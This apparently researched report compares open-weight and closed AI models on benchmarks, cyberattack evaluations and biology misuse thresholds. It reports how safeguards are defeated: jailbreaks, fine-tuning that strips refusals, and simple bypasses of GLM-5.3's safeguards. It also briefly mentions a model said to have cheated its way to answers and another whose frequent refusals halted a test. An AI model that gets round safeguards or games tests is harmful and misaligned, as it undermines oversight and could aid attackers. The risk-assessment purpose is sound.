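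The benchmark normally stops an agent after 70 messages. An agent that reaches this limit scores zero for the whole task, even for stages it had already completed. DeepSeek V4 Flash reached the limit on 12 of the 50 tasks. With a limit of 250 messages, it never reached the limit, and its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

At the 70-message limit, the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 0.69 and led the best closed model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 0.01, which is well within the margin of error. When Garg and colleagues raised the limit to 300, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash came first with 0.74, followed by Kimi K3 (0.72) and xAI's closed Grok 4.6 (0.71). Claude Opus 5 scored 0.69. GLM-5.3-Flash's run cost about $2, compared with $28 for Grok 4.6 and $50 for Opus 5.

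The researchers acknowledge that this order is uncertain. A separate run of GLM-5.3-Flash, made entirely at the higher limit, scored 0.70, which would have put it third. The main result combined an earlier run with new attempts at the two tasks the model had not finished.

This way of combining runs may slightly favour models that reached the limit, because it gives them a second attempt. In another run, GLM-5.3-Flash used up 250 messages on two tasks. When it tried again with a limit of 500, it finished them in 91 and 60 messages, so the second attempts would have succeeded under the old limit too. Ten models had some attempts replaced, and eight of them were open-weight. Replacing two attempts out of 50 tasks could have changed GLM-5.3-Flash's average by at most 0.04, but its lead over Kimi K3 was smaller than that.

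Reasoning settings had a similar effect. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B does not reason before answering by default. It scored 0.39 with reasoning off and 0.52 with it on, so a tester who left every model at its default would have underestimated Gemma by a quarter.

### How a change of metric reversed the leaders

Garg and colleagues then used new measures that score what an agent finally submitted. The original benchmark often gives credit for what the agent did or mentioned along the way. The table shows each group's median score with a 300-message limit.

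| Stage | Open-weight, original scoring | Closed, original scoring | Open-weight, new scoring | Closed, new scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify attack techniques | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Search the logs | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Write the detection query | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Write a portable detection rule | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

On the first two stages, the lead passes from open-weight to closed models. On the other two, the closed models' lead grows.

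The original method scores attack techniques by searching the agent's whole output, including its reasoning, for the right technique codes. It does not penalise wrong codes, so an agent can gain by mentioning many. The new method checks only the techniques listed in the finished rule and penalises wrong ones. OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models score 0.23 to 0.36 higher under the new method. These models return their reasoning in encrypted form, so the original method may have missed correct codes in that reasoning. If so, encryption would lower closed models' test scores without affecting the quality of their work.

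The original benchmark requires at least two different log searches that return results. GPT-5.6 Terra met that condition on only 52% of tasks, although on every task it tested the query it submitted. It ran four searches per task on average, compared with almost twelve for GLM-5.3-Flash, and the original method penalised it for needing fewer. The new method checks whether the agent tested its final query, which is closer to what an employer would care about.

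The reversal applies to the typical models in each group, not the best ones. The open-weight group includes several small models that lower its median, just as small models widened the gaps in the knowledge tests. Under the new scoring, the best open-weight and best closed models score within 0.04 of each other at every stage. For example, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8 leads at identifying techniques, while Grok 4.6 leads at writing queries.

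The AI judges could also bias the results, because every judge on the panel was an open-weight model that also took the test. But 72.5% of the weight in the original overall score needed no judge, and GLM-5.3-Flash scored the same to two decimal places when the researchers removed its own judgements. The new measures rely more on judges at some stages, especially for the detection rule, where the judges' majority grades agreed only 72% of the time.

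### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A fair comparison uses the same tasks, number of attempts and scoring rule for every model, and treats unfinished work the same way. It should also report enough repeated runs to show how much each score varies by chance.

Testing models in an identical setup can be unfair, because a prompt or harness designed for one model may hold another back, as GLM-5.2's mathematics results suggest. Testers can spend equal effort finding a good setup for each model, then report its results in both that setup and a shared one. The difference would show how much the model's performance depends on using a setup that suits it.

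Evaluators also need to choose limits on effort carefully, because limits of 70 messages, a million tokens and $50 favour different models. GLM-5.3-Flash sends many cheap messages, so it compares better with other models under a cost limit than under a message limit. Reporting scores at several limits would show whether a model cannot do a task or only needs a higher limit.

Testers of an open-weight model should name the exact weights, compression level and host. Before starting, they should reproduce a known score from a test about as long and as hard as the new one.

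The effects measured here, about 5 to 13 points, are large enough to create or hide many of the gaps between leading models, but much smaller than the 30-to-60-point gaps on Amazon's hardest tests. A bad setup could lower scores more on those longer tasks, but to explain the whole gap it would have to lower the open-weight models' scores by far more than in any of these examples.

The right setup also depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company choosing a product needs to know how the model performs with the host and software the company will use. Someone estimating what an open-weight model makes possible needs the best result any user could get, since people who download the weights can choose their own prompts, harness and budget.

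## Cyber evaluations: separate skills and whole attacks

Cybersecurity offers the most direct check on whether open-weight models fall further behind on long tasks than on short ones, because AISI gives the same models both kinds of test. Most of the short and long tests described so far came from different testers, who used different harnesses and sets of models. AISI's narrow tasks each test a particular skill, while its cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, require a model to carry out an attack from beginning to end.

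### AISI's narrow tasks and "The Last Ones"

AISI has 96 narrow tasks and uses 70 of them to compare models over time. They cover finding and exploiting flaws in software, working out how a program works when its source code isn't available, attacking websites, and cryptography. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. Eighteen suit someone technical with little security knowledge, such as a data analyst, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight need an expert with more than ten. Each model gets five attempts per task, each of up to 2.5 million tokens, and its score is its average success rate.

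"The Last Ones" is a range that imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network. AISI runs each model ten times, allows up to 100 million tokens per run, and records how many steps the model completes.

The steps on the range form a chain, so a model that cannot do step 12 never gets to try step 13. A single obstacle can therefore lower a model's score even if it has the skills for most of the later steps, whereas failing one narrow task doesn't stop it from attempting the others.

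### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

In July 2026, AISI published results for two open-weight models, which it chose because each may have been the strongest such model in cyber when it came out.

| Open-weight model | Narrow tasks | "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | level with Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
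| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

Both models trailed further on the range. AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, but V4-Pro's lag on the range must be at least seven, because Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old closed model, beat it. Sonnet 4.5 was not even among the leading cyber models of its time.

GLM-5.2's two lags differ by only one Anthropic release, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, so the underlying difference in ability could be small. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the range, then stalled. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model.

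CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber. Its estimate used separate puzzles and exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), not attacks on whole networks, so it supports AISI's narrow-task result but cannot confirm the longer lag on the range.

AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had put the lag at 6 to 10 months, so the gap in months seems to have narrowed, but the gap in ability may not have. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimates how quickly the length of the narrow tasks that frontier models can complete 80% of the time has been growing. AISI put the doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. With a doubling time of eight months, a model 6 to 10 months behind can handle tasks 42% to 59% as long as the frontier model can. With a doubling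 time of 4.7 months, a model four or five months behind can handle tasks 48% to 55% as long, so the shortfall is about the same. The February estimate covers the whole period since late 2024, so it is uncertain which rate suits the earlier lag.

### Lack of skill or lack of persistence

AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has far fewer ranges. In May it had only two, "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower". It reports that the two open-weight models did about as badly on its other ranges, so a quirk of one network is less likely to explain the results.

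The results also don't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan. Testers could distinguish these causes by starting a model just past the step where it usually stops. If GLM-5.2 then moved quickly through the following steps, a missing skill would be the more likely cause.

AISI did not look for the best setup for each open-weight model, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. It also ran them without using their developers' own services. As with other long tasks, a poor harness or host would probably lower scores more on the cyber range than on shorter tests.

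The narrow tasks had become too easy for the newest closed models. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more. By May, AISI had found that GPT-5.5 solved five of these six every time and Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the token limit. The tasks can therefore show that GLM-5.2 is level with Opus 4.6, but not how far ahead of both the newest models are. The ranges were still difficult for these models. Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three, and GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three. AISI cautioned that GLM-5.2's short lag did not show whether open-weight models would match these April models as quickly.

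### Kimi K3's partial exploits and one complete attack

The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July. The table gives the main results from their assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), with dashes for figures it does not include.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| ExploitBench tasks that ended in full code execution | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
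| Average step reached on "The Last Ones" | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete runs of "The Last Ones" | – | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the fix, then builds the most powerful exploit it can.

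ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress. It has 16 kinds of milestone, from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. The score is the share of available milestones that the model reaches across all tasks. If every milestone is available on every task, a score of 32% means an average of about five milestones per task. Models that differ greatly in their usefulness to an attacker could get this score. One might get part of the way on all 41 tasks, while another gains full control on about a third of them and achieves nothing on the rest.

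K3 fully completed none of the 41 tasks, so all its points came from the lower milestones. Its score alone makes it look much closer to the frontier. CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2%, less than twice K3's score, GPT-5.5 at 40.7% and Opus 4.8 at 38.1%. Forty-one tasks are too few to establish that K3 could never succeed, since a model with a true success rate of 9% could plausibly fail them all. But even 9% would be far below the strongest models' 49%. The count of full successes leaves out partial progress, so a model that almost completes a task is counted the same as one that barely starts.

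K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten runs, so no step was beyond it, although luck may have helped with some. AISI had no such evidence for GLM-5.2. K3's problem on this range was reliability. With only ten runs, its true completion rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so one success doesn't clearly separate it from GPT-5.5, which had three. K3's average of 17 steps, against 28.5 for the strongest models, is better evidence of a gap because it counts progress in every run.

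The two tests also show that a long task isn't necessarily a hard one. K3 completed the attack in "The Last Ones", which would take an expert 20 hours, but on ExploitBench it never gained full control through any of 41 individual flaws in V8. The network in "The Last Ones" has weak defences, a route built in by its designers, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. V8 is a real browser engine, and its flaws were not planted for a test. K3's failures on ExploitBench are therefore evidence against the idea that open-weight models have the individual skills and lack only the persistence to combine them.

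UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They call the assessment preliminary. Moonshot had not yet released the weights when they first published the assessment, and the way K3 was hosted limited which tests they could run. Their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability uses only ExploitBench. As in CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, the closed models ran with their outer safeguards off.

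### Two official scores for GLM-5.2

The 24% for GLM-5.2 in the joint assessment differs from the 21.4% that CAISI published two weeks earlier. Both reports describe the same 41 flaws, and neither explains the difference.

Chance could just about explain the difference. CAISI reported a standard error of 0.9 points for its figure, and if the later figure is equally precise, the two are about two standard errors apart. The setup may also have changed. For the first report, CAISI rewrote ExploitBench to run in its own testing software, limited each attempt to 300 messages, and used a compressed version of the weights. The joint assessment doesn't give these details or say whether the institutes ran GLM-5.2 again.

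K3 leads GLM-5.2 by 8 points on one figure and about 11 on the other. The 8-point lead is safer to use because both models' scores come from the same report.

### GLM-5.3 and Epoch AI's cyber index

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a month after K3's launch. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists the company's own scores as 54.4% on ExploitBench and 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests a model's ability to find known security flaws. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had scored 83.8% on CyberGym.

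Official testers have since supported the claim of a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own test of GLM-5.3 on 30 October and found it more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In September, CAISI had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and their own tests found that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete exploits without help.

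GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training, the training that follows the initial training on text. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. GLM-5.2's weakness at exploits was therefore not a limit set by its size or initial training. This fits the view that open-weight models trail where their developers have not yet built suitable training environments, and that they can catch up within months once they do.

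Whole attacks remained harder. The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated attacks with several dependent stages, and the model completed three at least once. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this was Irregular's best recorded result for an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026). Irregular first saw this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3's weights were released.

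Memory can also raise a model's scores for separate skills when the tests are built from public code. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which helped it find the flaw or confirm one it had already found. Closed models did this too, so memory does not necessarily favour open-weight models. Models have less to remember when a test uses a network made specially for it.

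Epoch AI combines cyber results in a version of its capabilities index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model on that index and matches the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) list scores of 157 for GPT-5.4 (March), 160 for GLM-5.3, 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview (both April), and 171 for the leaders in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They warn that some scores depend on only a few tests.

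Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months counts from March and April to October, when it published the comparison. Z.ai had released the weights at the end of August, and the first closed models to score at least 160 came out in April, so by release date an open-weight model came close to the April models on this index in four to five months. AISI found a similar lag on narrow tasks, where GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, so Epoch AI's longer figure is not a sign that open-weight models had fallen further behind since June.

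### Attacks on current browsers

Epoch AI then tested GLM-5.3 on software in everyday use. A browser's security fixes are published some time before they reach users, and during this "patch gap" an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw that remains in users' browsers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test in which GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours and only the information available when each version of Firefox came out. The model produced a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the fastest in 12 hours.

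Besides reading a published fix, the model had to combine several stages and recover from failed approaches. Its attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second flaw that nobody had made public. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 in total, including on building a realistic test environment and running preliminary experiments.

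No closed model took the same test, so the result can't be used to measure how far open models lag. The nearest comparison is in Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, which reports that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes. GLM-5.3's six out of six doesn't mean it is the better model, because Anthropic counted individual fixes, while GLM-5.3 needed only one way into each version and could choose among the fixes. Anthropic also required an exploit that ran code, while Epoch AI required one that read a file from the user's computer.

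Ament and colleagues spent about another $100,000 testing GLM-5.3 against Chrome, and it failed to break in. Z.ai reported that the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which uses flaws from Chrome's JavaScript engine. A model can evidently do well at exploiting that engine in isolation and still fail against the whole browser. Ament and colleagues do not consider the failure strong evidence that Chrome is safe from open-weight models, because better prompts might have succeeded and early results suggested that Kimi K3.1 Pro might be stronger at this kind of work.

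## What the gaps mean for misuse thresholds

A misuse threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or government says a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. Under the framework's 2025 wording for biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift" that lets them create known biological threats (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Counterfactual uplift is help beyond what they could have got without the model.

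Anthropic has changed its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) many times. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. In May 2026 it revised the threshold for producing novel chemical and biological weapons to match the threat more closely. Because the thresholds apply to different users and weapons, a model could cross a threshold for novices and still be of little use to a state laboratory.

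### Trailing the frontier and still crossing

A misuse threshold is an absolute level of capability, so open-weight models can cross it while still trailing closed ones. Suppose a closed model crosses a threshold in April. If open-weight models trail by four months on the relevant tasks, one of them will cross it around August. With a seven-month lag, that would happen around November. AISI therefore treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

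In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, Fasano and colleagues reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. GLM-5.3 still trailed Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cyber index, but anyone could download it.

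Crossing a threshold also has different consequences for an open-weight model. In 2024, Anthropic planned to safeguard models past its thresholds by vetting users, screening prompts and answers in real time, monitoring traffic afterwards, and quickly blocking new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). All of these require control over access to the model, which developers give up when they release the weights. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to act before release, by withholding or delaying the weights or making the model less capable. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks and used the time to have vetted security partners test the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

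### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the danger a release adds to that already posed by existing models, search engines and other tools. A dangerous model can add little marginal risk if an equally capable one is already available.

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI asked whether attackers could train the model to reach the High level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models. It answered no to both, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

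Judging each release only by its marginal risk overlooks how small increases accumulate. If every new open-weight model raised an attacker's chance of success by a tenth over the previous best, ten releases would multiply that chance by about 2.6, even though no single release looked important. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues recommend also considering absolute risk.

### The case that open-weight models are less dangerous than their scores

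Some of the gaps described in earlier sections seem reassuring, because serious misuse takes knowledge and long stretches of reliable work, and open-weight models trail in both. Their near-parity on headline benchmarks therefore overstates how dangerous they are.

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss offer some support. When the model failed at hacking tasks, the usual cause was general weakness as an agent. It misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. On five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor OpenAI's stronger o3 completed an attack without hints.

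A human attacker can do most of a long attack and use the model for one difficult step, such as writing an exploit. Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm from cyberattacks to come from advanced attackers who use AI to remove bottlenecks in their operations. These attackers do not need a model that can sustain a 20-hour attack alone.

The claim that open-weight models trail on long and knowledge-heavy work is partly true. They trail on Amazon's longest tasks and on AISI's simulated networks, but not on reasoning over documents of about 100,000 tokens. GLM-5.2 lags by almost seven months on complete attacks, which gives defenders some time but does not keep a capability from attackers for long.

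### When repeated attempts make up for unreliability

An attacker may need only one success. At 10% per attempt, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one.

Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step network attack in one of ten runs, so a 10% success rate is a realistic but very uncertain estimate. If K3's true rate is 1%, ten attempts have about a 10% chance of producing at least one success, and if it is 45%, at least one success is almost certain.

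Low running costs make retries easier. AISI compared each open-weight model with an older closed one of similar ability, using the developers' advertised prices.

| Model | One network attack run (100 million tokens) | One narrow task that both models in the pair always solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $1.19 | $0.28 |
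| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |

An attacker could run V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.5. If V4-Pro had a 1% chance of completing the attack on each run, 71 independent runs would give a 51% chance. If it lacks a skill that the attack needs, no number of runs will help. AISI did not report a complete attack by V4-Pro, so nobody knows which case applies. GLM-5.2 is stronger than V4-Pro, but Opus 4.6 costs less than twice as much as GLM-5.2.

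Attempts are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose a model averages 10% because it always breaks into one network in ten and never into the other nine. Ten attempts on the same network would still have a 10% chance of success, while attacking ten different networks, chosen at random, would give a 65% chance of breaking into at least one. Retrying therefore helps a criminal who will accept any victim more than a spy who needs a particular one.

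Real networks, unlike AISI's simulated ones, may have defenders who notice failed attempts. If each failure had a 30% chance of alerting someone who then shut the attacker out, the chance of success over ten attempts would fall from 65% to 27%. Further attempts would add almost nothing, because the defenders would almost certainly have responded by then.

However, much of an attacker's work happens where no defender can see it. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. They considered this feasible for a well-funded group searching open-source code for flaws on its own computers, but thought the number of attempts needed would likely deter attacks on live systems. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox fit the first case, since the model could develop and test them on a private copy of the browser.

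Retrying also depends on knowing when an attempt has worked. In hacking, a program can check whether an exploit gives control of the test machine and discard the failures. A novice following a model's laboratory instructions may not discover a false answer until an experiment fails days later, and may not know which step was wrong. Guessing by a model that lacks knowledge therefore hinders misuse more in biology than in hacking.

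### The case that release makes open weights more dangerous

People who worry about open-weight releases argue that nobody can undo a release, that users can remove a model's safeguards, and that later tools will make the same weights more capable.

A release is almost certainly permanent. Forkast puts Kimi K3's weights at 1.4 terabytes, small enough to fit on an ordinary hard drive, and Moonshot cannot recall the copies. The marginal risk from an old model falls as better open-weight models appear, but the capability available to attackers never drops below that of the best model already released.

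Closed models are not secure either. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that testers at the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. The developer of a closed model can fix these flaws once it learns of them and ban people who exploit them. A fair comparison therefore sets an open-weight model without safeguards against a closed model whose safeguards sometimes fail.

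Removing refusals from an open-weight model takes little skill compared with building one. Wallace and colleagues briefly trained gpt-oss further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA. One skilled person can do this and publish the result, and "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models are already available.

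Attackers may not need to retrain a model to get past its safeguards. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests using simple techniques. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, but AISI, which has none, also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open-weight models. V4-Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, in which case AISI repeated the request.

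Removing a model's refusals makes its existing abilities available but doesn't add new ones. Whether further work can add them depends on who does it. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2, and it was far better at building exploits even though it had the same base model. People who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June therefore already had a model that could be developed into a much better one for hacking.

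OpenAI's attempt to improve gpt-oss at hacking was much less successful. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least $1 million of computing, and used OpenAI's own training methods. The gains on professional-level puzzles were within the margin of error, and three other techniques added at most four percentage points. But the researchers had only 264 training puzzles and no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI had also already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent, which left less room for improvement.

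These results suggest a serious possibility that an open-weight model will be improved after release, mainly if a capable developer invests in suitable training tasks. Because released weights cannot be recalled, underestimating a model is a more serious mistake, but this is not by itself evidence that a particular model has crossed a threshold.

Defenders also gain from open weights. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls that claim overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware group can. Whether open weights help defenders more than attackers probably depends on how quickly potential victims can repair their software.

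### Biology: willingness to answer and ability to help

A misuse threshold concerns a model's ability to answer dangerous questions correctly. Refusal tests measure only whether it will answer, and a model may refuse a question it could answer correctly or give a wrong answer to one it accepts.

The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks (those with both peaceful and harmful applications) that SaferAI gave it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. SaferAI also judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at such tasks.

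CAISI used a private set of sensitive biology questions to test how willing models were to answer. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the US models, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI graded whether each answer complied and how much relevant detail it contained, but not whether it was accurate, so a detailed but useless answer would still count as a failure of the safeguards.

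The wording of a request can affect whether a model complies. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests but never refused during ten exploit-building tasks that stated no harmful purpose. SaferAI may therefore have found no refusals because of how it presented its tasks.

OpenAI's worst-case study shows that testing only the released version of an open-weight model can understate its potential for misuse. The released gpt-oss scored zero on a set of free-response questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to comply and improved its biology skills, it beat the human expert baseline of 20%.

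The same study suggests that gpt-oss was not a large advance towards biological weapons by 2025 standards. OpenAI gave it a web browser and trained it on biology data and on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It then scored one point above o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and below o3 on OpenAI's three other tests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold. The modified gpt-oss was still worse than human experts at debugging procedures. On four outside tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

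OpenAI did not give rival open-weight models the extra training it gave gpt-oss, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them. The comparison therefore overstated gpt-oss's marginal risk, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that this risk was small.

The result is weak evidence about newer models. By July 2025 OpenAI was treating one closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. If open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to ten months in biology, as they have on many general and cyber tests, an open-weight model would have reached a similar level between November 2025 and May 2026. This is an extrapolation, because nobody has published an equally careful measurement of the lag in biology.

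### What happened when novices tried the laboratory work

A model that scores high on biology questions may not be able to help someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who spent eight weeks attempting harmless tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety filters off.

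| Outcome | With AI models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but participants with AI got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates on 21 of 22 recorded steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

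The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise these mistakes or ask good follow-up questions. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to more than 17%. The exception was a test of long-form virology questions, where people without AI scored slightly higher. Together, the two studies support the view that benchmark scores overstate what a novice could do in a laboratory.

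The gaps do not show that today's open-weight models are below the threshold. The laboratory trial used closed models from mid-2025, and CAISI has since found the open-weight GLM-5.2 similar in general ability to GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. So few participants finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It also left out trained biologists, who could catch a model's mistakes and might gain more from its help.

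### Moonshot's removal of cyberattack data

An open-weight model may trail the frontier because its developer deliberately held it back. Moonshot found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was getting better at attacking software during training, even though the company had not set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It removed both before releasing the weights and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

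Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these removals. In its internal test, a model received a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to exploit a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of tasks within three attempts, and the released one solved 81.0%.

The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker might make up the difference with a few more attempts. If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, the filtered model would match the unfiltered one's three-attempt score in five attempts. Some tasks are probably much harder than others, so catching up would take more attempts than that. An attacker could also try training the missing skills back in, and Moonshot's comparison does not show how much that would cost.

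The experiment makes any gap between open-weight and closed models in hacking harder to interpret. Part of K3.1 Pro's shortfall comes from a decision about training data. Another developer with the same resources could decide differently, and this part of the gap could then disappear with the next release.

Moonshot's stated aim is to avoid releasing open weights that extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Maier adds that Moonshot places K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This test is relative, so it would permit releasing a very dangerous model if a closed one were already more capable, even though the closed model's developer might still be screening its users.

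### What to measure before ruling on a threshold

An evaluator first needs a threshold that specifies the user, the harmful task, the time and money available, and the help that person could get elsewhere. "Useful for biological weapons" is too vague to test, but an evaluator could in principle use harmless substitutes to test whether a model doubles the chance that a novice with a year and $50,000 can make a known virus.

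For an open-weight model, the evaluator should test the strongest version that a malicious user could plausibly obtain. This means removing refusals, trying extra training on relevant tasks, and using a good harness with a generous limit on attempts. Scores from the model as released are a lower bound on what such a user could achieve. The evaluator should also report the cost of this work, since a result that takes $1 million of training is relevant to a state but not to most criminals.

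Hacking tests should record the average success rate, the success rate for each target over repeated attempts, and the number of failures a defender would have seen. Some test networks need active defenders. In biology tests, experts should grade the model's answers for accuracy, and then people should try to use those answers in trials. The trials should include trained biologists and a comparison group that uses the best open-weight model already available, so that the results also show marginal risk.

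Evaluators of open weights also need a margin for later improvement, because they cannot withdraw the model if someone makes it more capable. The size of that margin is hard to choose. Anthropic's early policy included a sixfold "scaling buffer" for a similar purpose, but by October 2024 the company had concluded that it could not predict such buffers with confidence.

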